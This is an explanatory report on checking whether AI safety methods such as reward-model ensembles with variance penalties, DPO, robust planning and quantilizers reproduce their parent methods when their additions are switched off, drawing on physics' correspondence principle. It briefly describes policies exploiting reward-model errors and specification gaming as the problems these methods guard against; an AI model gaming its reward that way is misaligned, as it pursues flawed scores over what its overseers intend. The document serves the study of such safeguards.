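# Checking that a new AI safety method matches its parent method when its additions are switched off

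## Safety methods as additions to an older method

Many AI safety methods add something to an older method, such as a penalty on doubtful rewards or a correction for mislabelled data. The addition usually has a number that sets its strength, and setting that number to zero should give back the older method. Researchers can test whether it does, both in the mathematics and in the code.

A small example comes from the training of language models, where a *reward model*, a neural network trained on human comparisons, scores the system's answers. Reward models make mistakes, and training a system to score well tends to exploit them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, with different random seeds, and tried several ways of combining the scores. One of them takes the mean and subtracts a multiple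 of the variance. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and $k$ reward models with mean score $\bar R$, it reads

$$R_\lambda(x,y)=\bar R(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i(x,y)-\bar R(x,y)\big)^2 .$$

Suppose the five models give answer A the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give answer B a score of 2.5. With $\lambda = 0$ the formula is the plain mean, and A wins by 3 to 2.5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that worked best when Coste and colleagues picked the top answer out of many samples, A falls to 1 because its scores have a variance of 4. B stays at 2.5 and wins, so the single score of 7 no longer decides the outcome.

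The *parent method* is the older method that a new one extends, here training on the mean score of five reward models. The *addition* is the new part, here the variance penalty. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 removes the penalty but keeps the average over five models, so the parent is not standard training, which uses a single reward model.

Papers often claim in passing that a new method "reduces to" or "recovers" its parent. Testing such claims has no settled name, so this report uses the term *reduction check* for a test of whether the new method gives the same result as its parent when the addition should have no effect. An ordinary ablation removes a component and measures how much performance the system loses. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) traces this practice to the computer scientist Allen Newell. An ablation can show a large loss without establishing whether the remaining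 method matches the parent, which is what a reduction check tests.

If a new method with its addition switched off gives different results from its parent, the two methods differ in something besides the addition. Any difference between the full method's results and the parent's then cannot be attributed to the addition alone.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The most familiar parent method in work on language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It uses *preference pairs*, each made up of a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y_w$ and $y_l$, of which a person preferred $y_w$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. In the pipeline they describe, a language model already trained on good examples produces two answers to each prompt, and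 human labellers choose between them.

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ behind the choices and sets

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Two answers with equal rewards are each chosen half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward answer has a 73% chance of being chosen, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. A reward model is fitted by adjusting the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is done by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

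Under the Bradley-Terry model, the weaker answer still wins 27% of the time at a score gap of 1, but its chance of winning approaches zero as the gap grows. If labellers (or the software that records their clicks) flip a quarter of all labels regardless of the gap, the better answer can never win more than 75% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula no longer fits. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement among annotators at 60 to 75%, and deliberately mislabelled 25% of their own data to imitate it. Several methods therefore add a correction for flipped labels to a parent method that assumes there are none.

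### The RLHF objective and its optimum

Once there is a reward model, RLHF trains a *policy*, the rule by which the system chooses its words, to score well on it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy $\pi$ for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's own answers, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives three purposes for the penalty: it limits the exploitation of errors in the reward by keeping the policy near a capable reference, it preserves variety in the answers, and it makes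 the optimization problem well-posed. Rafailov and colleagues add that the first purpose matters because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

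The policy $\pi^*$ is the reference policy with the probability of each answer multiplied by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. To see that it is optimal, dividing the objective by $\beta$ and changing its sign turns the problem into minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-r/\beta$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$, averaged over prompts. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

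The optimal policy depends strongly on $\beta$. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 1. The optimal policy prefers the better answer by odds of 1.1 to 1 at $\beta = 10$, 2.7 to 1 at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. The formula holds for a policy that can take any form, but a neural network trained for a limited number of steps only approximates the optimum. This matters for any reduction check because two methods with the same theoretical optimum may still produce different systems.

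### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same optimum to do without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to estimate well. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains of the reward is a quantity $h_\theta$ that can be computed from the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the reference, with $\theta$ standing for the network's weights. The loss is the Bradley-Terry one with this implied reward in place of a separate reward model:

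$$h_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Minimizing the DPO loss raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference. Rafailov and colleagues also showed that a pair influences the policy most when the implied reward $h_\theta$ ranks its answers in the wrong order. This is sensible for clean data, but it also gives a mislabelled pair a heavy weight when the policy ranks its answers correctly, because the pair then looks wrongly ordered. DPO has therefore itself become a parent method for losses that try to reduce the weight of such pairs.

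### Value functions and the trouble with recorded data

RLHF usually scores a whole answer once, at the end. A robot or a course of medical treatment involves a long chain of actions, where an early choice matters mostly for what it makes possible later. Reinforcement learning deals with this through *value functions*. The value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on, with a reward $t$ steps away shrunk by a factor $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. As Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) set out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the best achievable values satisfy

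$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Q-learning makes a procedure of this equation. For each observed step it computes the right-hand side from the current estimates, treats the result as a target, and moves the estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards it. The policy then picks the action with the highest estimate.

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the procedure learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try out actions. Medicine is the standard example, because hospitals have plenty of treatment records but would not let a half-trained policy treat patients.

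The maximum in the target causes overestimation. It ranges over all actions, including those that nobody took in that state, whose values the network can only extrapolate. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The errors average out to zero, but the largest of the ten estimates is $+1$ with probability 1023/1024. This overestimate goes into the target for the preceding state, and from there into the target for the state before that. A learner that could act would take the overrated action, get a lower reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but a learner with only recorded data can't do this.

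In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) isolated the effect with an experiment on a simulated hopping robot. They trained two agents together for a million time steps, using the same algorithm and the same store of experience. One agent controlled the robot and filled the store, while the other only learned from it. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. Since the data were identical, poor data cannot explain the gap. An agent trained on recordings of an expert also soon strayed from the expert's actions and failed to learn.

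More data only partly solves the problem. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out that the problem worsens when data are scarce, because more actions are missing and networks extrapolate less reliably. But Levine and colleagues show learning curves from an earlier experiment on another simulated robot. Performance first rose and then fell sharply as training went on, and enlarging the dataset did not generally prevent the fall.

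A common response is *pessimism*, which means lowering estimated rewards or values where the estimate is uncertain. For example, conservative Q-learning adds a term that lowers the values of actions outside the data. The variance penalty on reward models uses the same idea, and Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) connect the two explicitly in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

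### Planning for the worst member of an uncertainty set

Robust optimization addresses uncertainty about how the environment works. The standard description of an environment is a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, actions, rewards and probabilities $P$ of moving between states. Ordinary planning takes $P$ as given and looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return $R(\pi,P)$. In practice, $P$ is estimated from limited observations, and a policy that does well under the estimate $\hat P$ may do badly under slightly different probabilities.

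Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, presents the robust alternative. One first gathers all plausible transition probabilities into an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$ and then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

Robust planning is like a game in which the planner announces a policy and an opponent then picks the member of an uncertainty set that is worst for that policy. A simple uncertainty set contains every $P$ whose entries all lie within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding entries in $\hat P$, and $\varepsilon$ is called its *radius*.

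A small example in Grand-Clément's notes shows how much the set of models can affect the result. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and the system then returns to the start. Two models differ in which action leads to the good state. With only one model in the set, the planner takes the right action every time, for a return of $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about 4.7 when $\gamma = 0.9$. With both in the set, the best policy without memory tosses a coin at each visit to the starting state, which halves the return. A policy with memory can get about 4.3 by tossing the coin once, observing where the action leads, and then always choosing the action that reaches the good state. Adding the second model therefore lowers the guaranteed return and makes memory useful, whereas memory never helps in an ordinary Markov decision process.

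When the uncertainty set of a robust MDP contains only one model, there is no minimum over models to take, and the problem reduces to ordinary planning. *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (2013) states this reduction in one sentence of its preliminaries. If the set is instead defined by a radius $\varepsilon$ around an estimated model $\hat P$, setting $\varepsilon = 0$ leaves only $\hat P$, so the parent method is planning with the estimated model rather than the true one.

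### The off setting and the trivial case

The *off setting* is the parameter value meant to disable the addition, such as $\lambda = 0$ for the variance penalty or $\varepsilon = 0$ for the uncertainty set. In a *trivial case*, the addition stays on but has nothing to correct. Answer B from the opening example is a trivial case for the variance penalty. All five reward models gave it 2.5, so the variance is zero and the score is 2.5 whether $\lambda$ is 0.5 or 50. For a method that corrects mislabelled preferences, the trivial case is a dataset with no labelling errors.

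Setting $\lambda$ to 0 and using an answer on which the reward models agree are different tests, although both can give the same number. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 disables the penalty however much the models disagree, while agreement leaves the penalty on with nothing to penalize. Each test catches mistakes that the other misses. If the code averages the squared scores instead of the squared deviations from the mean, the mistake has no effect at $\lambda = 0$, but on answer B, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the code subtracts 3.125 when it should subtract nothing. If the code computes the variance correctly but uses a fixed 0.5 in place of $\lambda$, it passes on answer B but fails at $\lambda = 0$, where it gives answer A a score of 1 instead of 3.

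A safety method's addition can have no effect even when something is wrong. If five reward models overrate an answer by the same amount, they agree perfectly, so the variance penalty is zero and the new method repeats its parent's mistake. It still passes the reduction check because it matches its parent. Such shared errors can happen in practice, and Hahami and colleagues cite earlier work noting that ensemble members can share failure modes.

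A safety method can behave differently from its parent even when the error it guards against is absent. Suppose a robust planner has a radius of 0.1 and its estimate $\hat P$ happens to be exactly right. The planner cannot detect this, so it still optimizes for the worst model in the set. It may well choose a different policy from ordinary planning and earn less as a result, even if the derivation and the code are correct.

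## When a new method should match its parent

It is not necessarily a mistake that the robust planner earns less when the estimate is correct, but someone who adopted it after being promised that its protection would not reduce earnings could still fairly complain. Whether a new method should match its parent depends on what people claim about it, and each reason for requiring a match relies on an assumption that is true of only some methods.

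### Reasons for requiring a match

The usual reason to require a match is to learn how much of an improvement comes from the addition. Suppose a system trained with a variance penalty scores 70 on some test, and its parent scores 64. If the new program scores 68 with the penalty switched off ($\lambda = 0$), four of the six points came from something else, perhaps longer training or a different scaling of the rewards. The penalty adds the other two points on top of those changes, but it might add more or less to the unmodified parent. This assumes that the off setting removes the whole addition and nothing else. Fujimoto and Gu argue for minimal changes in offline reinforcement learning partly because of the same concern about where improvements come from.

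A match can also show that a safety method does not worsen results where there is no risk, which matters to anyone deciding whether to adopt it. This assumes that something in the data distinguishes safe cases from risky ones. For the variance penalty, that signal is agreement among the reward models. The robust planner has no such signal, so requiring it to match ordinary planning whenever its estimate happens to be right would remove all its protection.

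The comparison also helps catch coding errors. A training program with a wrong sign or a missing term often still runs and produces a score, and a poor score looks like a weak idea. With the additions switched off, the programmer knows the result should match the parent's, provided that the parent's own code is sound. Crowther's *What is the point of reduction in science?* describes a similar check in physics, where an established theory can serve as a kind of data for a new one. Crowther calls the matching of theories partly a "shortcut to results", since physicists who have linked a new theory to a well-tested one need not derive every old result again.

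The last reason is that a method that fails when the problem it corrects is absent will probably also fail when the problem is small, which is more common in practice. For example, a correction for flipped labels that spoils training on clean data will probably spoil it when 1% of the labels are wrong. Some model-based methods in offline reinforcement learning fail even with a perfect model. But expecting the same result with few errors as with none assumes that results change gradually as the problem shrinks. Philosophers of physics have disputed assumptions of this kind for decades.

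### The precedent from physics

Physicists often call the demand for a match Niels Bohr's correspondence principle, though Bohr used the name for something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr's Correspondence Principle*, scholars still disagree about what he meant. One reading is that every jump an electron can make between orbits corresponds to one harmonic of its classical motion. The familiar version appears in a 1933 textbook by Max Born, which required quantum mechanics to give the same results as classical mechanics for large masses and large orbits. When the physicist Léon Rosenfeld suggested to Bohr that the principle was about this kind of agreement, Bohr protested that such agreement was not a principle but "an obvious requirement for the theory".

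Relativity meets the requirement neatly. Palacios, in *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, gives the momentum of a body with rest mass $m_0$ and speed $v$ as

$$p=\frac{m_0v}{\sqrt{1-(v/c)^2}}=m_0v\left(1+\frac{1}{2}\frac{v^2}{c^2}+\frac{3}{8}\frac{v^4}{c^4}+\cdots\right),$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Newton's formula is $m_0v$. The two differ by about 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light, and by five parts in a billion at the speed of the Earth in its orbit. At $v=0$ they agree exactly, but that agreement is worthless, because both give zero and so would $7m_0v$. The informative comparison is at small speeds above zero, where the ratio of the two momenta approaches 1.

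In 1971 the philosopher Heinz Post turned the demand into a rule for science in general. A new theory should turn into its predecessor under the conditions in which tests have confirmed the predecessor. Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, writes the rule as

$$S^*=T(L\mid Q).$$

$L$ is the new theory, $Q$ the condition that restricts it, $T$ a translation between the two vocabularies, and $S^*$ the well-confirmed part of the old theory. In a reduction check, $L$ would be the new method, $Q$ the off setting, and $S^*$ the part of the parent's behaviour that people have reason to trust. The rule allows the new theory to contain more than the old one. Hartmann cites the relativistic formula $E=m_0c^2$, which stays the same at low speeds and has no classical counterpart. Similarly, an ensemble with $\lambda=0$ still yields a variance that a single reward model cannot supply, and this does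 not count as a mismatch.

Post advised discarding theories that break the rule. The only clear violation Post found was quantum mechanics, and Post took this as a fault in the theory rather than in the rule. Few physicists would agree, and a rule that might reject their best theory is a poor requirement for accepting one. Other philosophers, including Hans Radder, think quantum mechanics satisfies a suitable version of the rule.

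A theory can reduce to its predecessor in several ways, which is part of the difficulty. Liboff (1984), in *The correspondence principle revisited*, pointed out that increasing the quantum number $n$ and shrinking Planck's constant $h$ are not always equivalent. A particle of mass $m$ in a one-dimensional box of length $L$ has energies $n^2h^2/8mL^2$, so jumps between neighbouring levels give the frequencies $(2n+1)h/8mL^2$. These stay $h/4mL^2$ apart however large $n$ becomes, whereas a classical particle can bounce at any frequency. Only shrinking $h$ closes these gaps. The variance penalty likewise fades either as $\lambda$ falls or as the reward models converge, and someone who reports a match should say which they varied.

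According to the philosopher Larry Laudan, an old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if the new theory assigns a value to every variable that the old one does, and those values are equal or very close under some conditions that the new theory allows. DPO fails the first condition if the parent is a pipeline with a separate reward model. DPO never computes $Z(x)$, so it recovers the difference between two answers' rewards but not the score that the reward model would give to either. The second condition excludes settings that make no sense within the new method, such as zero for a parameter that appears in a denominator.

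### When behaviour at the limit differs from behaviour near it

Researchers who write that a method "reduces to" its parent are following physicists, who say that a newer theory reduces to an older one. Philosophers usually say that the older theory reduces to the newer one, as Thomas Nickles observed in 1973. In the physicists' sense, the newer theory should approach the older one as some parameter $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Robert Batterman argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* that this works only if the limit is *regular*, meaning that the solutions for small $\varepsilon$ smoothly approach the solution at $\varepsilon=0$. In a *singular* limit, the solution at $\varepsilon=0$ differs in kind from the solutions for small $\varepsilon$.

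Batterman illustrates the difference with two quadratic equations. The roots of $x^2+x-9\varepsilon=0$ move smoothly to $0$ and $-1$ as $\varepsilon$ vanishes. The equation $\varepsilon x^2+x-9=0$ has the single root $x=9$ at $\varepsilon=0$, but two roots for every positive $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.001$ they are about $8.9$ and $-1009$. The second root goes to minus infinity as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, so looking only at $\varepsilon=0$ would miss it. Berry (2002), in *Singular Limits*, gives an everyday example. Finding half a maggot in a bitten apple is worse than finding a whole one, and finding a third is worse still, but finding none is not the worst case.

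DPO has a singular limit at $\beta=0$, where the implied reward $h_\theta$ is zero for every policy, so the loss is always $\log 2$ and training changes nothing. For small positive $\beta$, however, the policy that minimizes the loss is extreme. In the earlier example of two answers whose rewards differ by 1, halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the odds on the better answer from 22,000 to 1 to almost 500 million to 1. Someone who tested only $\beta=0$ would find the reference policy unchanged and might wrongly conclude that the optimum for a small $\beta$ is close to it.

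Batterman concludes that reduction fails where limits are singular. Many philosophers disagree, and Palacios reviews the dispute over boiling water. In the standard theory of molecules, a perfectly abrupt change from liquid to vapour requires infinitely many molecules. Batterman's critics use simple models and computer simulations to argue that large finite systems already behave in approximately the same way. Whoever is right about physics, researchers can use a similar procedure to test a new method. Running it with its additions set to several small values shows whether its results approach the parent's, which is better evidence than a match at zero alone.

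Some matches hold only on average. Berry considers two flashlights shining on the same patch of wall. If each alone gives a brightness of 1, treating light as rays gives a total of 2, but in the wave theory the brightness at a point can be anywhere from 0 to 4. The average is still 2, and the bright and dark fringes are far too fine to see. Similarly, two equivalent training programs that draw random numbers in a different order can produce different systems from the same data, even if their average results agree.

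### Objections

Some methods replace their parent instead of extending it. Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* gives many examples of theories that did this, including Copernican astronomy, which gave up the equant, one of Ptolemy's devices for describing planetary motion. Laudan also knows of nobody who criticized the wave theory of light for abandoning the mechanisms of the particle theory. The choice between extending and replacing can stay open for years. Hartmann describes physicists who tried to explain high-temperature superconductors by following the established theory of ordinary ones, while others proposed theories that do not return to it in any limit. These cases are a good objection to requiring every new method to match its parent. Even so, Crowther requires any new theory to be at least as successful as the old one. A replacement for RLHF needs no setting that restores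 RLHF, but its developers should still test it on the tasks that RLHF handles well.

Another complaint is that a pass can be cheap, because anyone can attach a switch to any method. Take the parent's loss and an arbitrary new loss, and define

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{parent}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{new}}.$$

A method that uses $\lambda$ to mix a new loss into the parent's loss matches the parent at $\lambda=0$, however bad the new loss is. So does a program with a special line of code that runs the old program whenever $\lambda$ is zero. Palacios reports a similar worry about one formal account of reduction, which could count an ad hoc mathematical link between unrelated theories as a success. The worry is fair, but it applies only to passes, because a failure can still be strong evidence of an error. If half of all new programs contain a serious error,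 and sound programs pass 99% of the time while faulty ones pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the chance that a program is sound from 50% to only 62%, while a failure lowers it to about 2%. Harder tests make a pass stronger evidence. Tests at small nonzero values of $\lambda$ expose the special line of code, and a trivial case with the addition at its normal strength can expose a bad new loss in the mixture.

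If the parent method is faulty, the new method with its additions switched off should match a corrected version of the parent. Successful theories in physics often match their predecessors in this way. Palacios gives the example of Galileo's law, on which a body falling near the Earth's surface has constant acceleration. Newton's theory implies that the acceleration depends on the distance from the Earth's centre, so it is about 0.003% weaker 100 metres up. Newton's theory would be worse if it gave Galileo's law exactly. Similarly, suppose researchers developing a new method find and repair an error in the parent's code. With the addition off, their program should differ from the published parent and match a repaired copy. If they compare their program only with the published version, they will attribute the effect of the repair to the addition.

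A harder objection is that an addition may help for reasons other than its stated one. Suppose that all mean scores are positive and that the reward models disagree more about highly rated answers, so that the variance equals $c\bar R$ for some constant $c$. The penalized reward is then $(1-\lambda c)\bar R$. The optimal policy in RLHF depends only on the reward divided by $\beta$, so as long as $\lambda c$ is below 1, the penalty has the same effect as raising $\beta$ to $\beta/(1-\lambda c)$. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $c=0.4$, that is a 25% increase. The program would pass the check at $\lambda=0$ and the gain would come from the penalty, but researchers could get the same gain by raising $\beta$ in the parent. A reduction check cannot detect this, so finding out why an addition works takes a separate comparison. The trivial case does give a hint. If a correction for flipped labels improves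 results on clean labels, researchers have no reason to abandon it, but they should change their explanation of why it works.

The best learning rate with the addition on may be a poor one with it off. Suppose the full method scores 70, and its parent scores 60 at the same learning rate but 68 at its own best one. The addition appears to add 10 points in the first comparison but only 2 in the second. To measure the gain fairly, the parent needs its own tuning, with as many trials as the new method had. The reduction check doesn't require this separate tuning, because two programs that carry out the same computation match at every learning rate.

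### A rule of use

The match to require depends on the claim.

| Claim | Match to require |
|---|---|
| The gain comes from the addition | Exact at the off setting, with the same data, seeds and tuning |
| The addition costs nothing when there is nothing to correct | Approximate in the trivial case, with the addition at its normal strength |
| The addition guards against errors that the data cannot reveal | Exact at the off setting; none in the trivial case, where the authors should report the cost |
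| The new method replaces its parent | None at any setting, but results at least as good where the parent works well |

The match should be exact in the mathematics and in calculations that involve no chance. Where randomness makes this impossible, researchers can require average results to agree within an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference in performance that still counts as a match. They have to fix the margin before the runs, or they could widen it to fit the results. Equal scores are also weaker evidence than a derivation, because two quite different training programs can reach the same score by coincidence. A claim about the source of a gain therefore needs a derivation as well as equal scores. Crowther makes a similar distinction between theories that merely reproduce an older theory's successes and theories that do so because the successful parts of the older one follow from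 them.

The author is the first person responsible for showing that the methods match, because the author makes the claim and has both programs. The author also has to name the parent precisely, for example as training on the mean of five reward models rather than on a single one. When a paper credits a gain to its addition, a reviewer can ask which method is the parent, what setting switches the addition off and what the comparison showed, without having to run anything. If the paper claims only that the whole package performs better, the reviewer has less reason to insist on these details.

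A deployer who relies on a method's promise to add safety without reducing performance has to repeat the trivial-case test on their own data. An author may have shown that the penalty stays near zero on a public benchmark, where the reward models give similar scores. On a hospital's questions, the same models may give different scores even to good answers, which would raise the penalty, and only the hospital can test for that.

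## Choosing the setting that switches the addition off

A new method usually differs from its parent in several places, and one parameter rarely controls them all. Researchers can write out the formulas and training recipes of both methods side by side to find every difference. They then need a way to undo each one.

If the parent of the variance penalty is standard RLHF on a single reward model, the formulas differ in two numbers, the weight $\lambda$ and the number of reward models $k$. Setting $\lambda=0$ removes the penalty but leaves the average over five models in place. Setting $k=1$ removes both, whatever the value of $\lambda$, because a single score always equals its own mean. This switches the addition off completely in the formula, but the code may fail, since many statistics routines divide by $k-1$ when they compute a variance, which gives zero divided by zero. The recipes may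 also differ in ways that can't be set to zero, such as a longer training run. Researchers then have to make the same change in the parent or undo it in the new method.

Researchers can find the trivial case by asking which error the addition corrects, imagining data without that error, and calculating what the addition does there. The calculation is needed because intuition can mislead. Suppose five reward models agree exactly on how much better one answer to a prompt is than another, but their scores for that prompt are shifted by $-2$, $-1$, $0$, $1$ and $2$. The models disagree about every score, the variance is 2, and a penalty with $\lambda=0.5$ subtracts 1 from each answer's score. Yet Rafailov and colleagues proved that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. So the penalty is nonzero here but doesn't change the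 optimal policy. In other methods, such as robust planning, the addition changes the result even though there is no error to correct.

| Addition | Off setting | Trivial case | Match in the trivial case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction for flipped labels | Assumed flip rate of 0 | No flipped labels | Depends on the loss |
| Reward ensemble with variance penalty | $\lambda=0$ (parent: mean score) or $k=1$ (parent: one reward model) | All models give the same scores | Yes |
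| Robust planning | Radius $\varepsilon=0$ | The estimated model is exactly right | Not in general, because the planner still prepares for the worst model |
| Conservative value learning | Weight of 0 on the conservative term | Plentiful data on every action in every state | Not in general, because the term can still distort values |
| Impact penalty | Weight of 0 | A task with no harmful side effects | Not in general, because the penalty also counts harmless changes |

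### DPO with beta set to zero

In RLHF, setting $\beta=0$ removes the KL penalty and leaves pure reward maximization. DPO comes from the same objective, and it is natural to expect $\beta=0$ to do the same there. But in DPO, $\beta$ multiplies the whole implied reward. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts it, the KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model, so the loss contains no separate penalty that one could drop. At $\beta=0$ the loss is $\ln 2$ for every policy, and the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived confirms that training changes nothing:

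$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_l)-h_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The factor $\beta$ in front makes the gradient zero.

An example with three possible answers shows how far apart the results are. Answer A has a reward of 1, and answers B and C each have a reward of 2.

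| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Optimum at $\beta=1$ | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Optimum at $\beta=0.1$ | 0.007% | 75% | 25% |
| Optimum as $\beta$ approaches 0 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| RLHF at exactly $\beta=0$ | 0% | any split of 100% between B and C | |
| DPO at exactly $\beta=0$ | 60% | 30% | 10% |

RLHF at $\beta=0$ is close to the limit of RLHF as $\beta$ approaches 0, but does not match it exactly. Without the penalty, every split between B and C is equally good, whereas the optimum for any positive $\beta$ keeps the reference's ratio of three to one. The difference would be larger if there were a fourth answer with a reward of 3 that the reference never gives. RLHF at $\beta=0$ would always choose that answer, but the optimum for a positive $\beta$ would never choose it, because the optimum multiplies the reference's probability for that answer, which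 is zero.

DPO at $\beta=0$ gives the reference policy, which RLHF approaches when $\beta$ becomes very large. A test that a huge penalty keeps the policy at the reference will therefore pass even if the programmer enters zero by mistake. Other literatures use $\beta$ in the opposite sense. In *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019), $\beta$ measures the resources that allow a decision-maker to depart from a prior, so a decision-maker with $\beta=0$ stays at the prior and one with unlimited resources is fully rational.

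Small positive values of $\beta$ need care too, because the result depends on how the program updates the weights. At the start of training, the gradient at $\beta=0.001$ is a hundredth of the gradient at $\beta=0.1$. Under plain gradient descent with a fixed number of steps, the policy therefore stays close to the reference, even though its optimum is extreme. Adam, a common optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, largely cancels this factor, so the policy can move far from the reference. The useful check is to compare DPO with RLHF at the same positive $\beta$, on a problem small enough to calculate both optima.

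### Quantilizers and their two parents

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer* as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated utility. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as those people tend to take, and ranks the actions by estimated utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to the actions' base probabilities. For example, with $q=0.1$ it samples from the top 10%.

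A quantilizer has two parent methods, one at each end of the range of $q$. At $q=1$ it samples from the whole base distribution, so it is a pure imitator. As $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among actions with some probability under the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states both limits and excludes $q=0$ from the definition, which divides by $q$. With finitely many actions, a small enough positive $q$ gives the maximizer exactly. If there are 100 equally likely actions, the quantilizer takes the single best one at $q=0.01$, so a check can require an exact match with the maximizer at that setting.

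The attraction of a quantilizer is a bound on harm. It never chooses an action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution $D$ does. Write $Q_q(a)$ for its probability of choosing action $a$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. This holds even if the cost is unknown. Suppose one of the 100 actions is a disaster costing 1,000, the others cost nothing, and the faulty utility estimate ranks the disaster first. The expected cost is 10 at $q=1$, 100 at $q=0.1$ and 1,000 at $q=0.01$, exactly equal to the bound in each case. As $q$ falls towards 0, the quantilizer's behaviour approaches the maximizer's, but the bound grows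 without limit, so the maximizer has no such guarantee.

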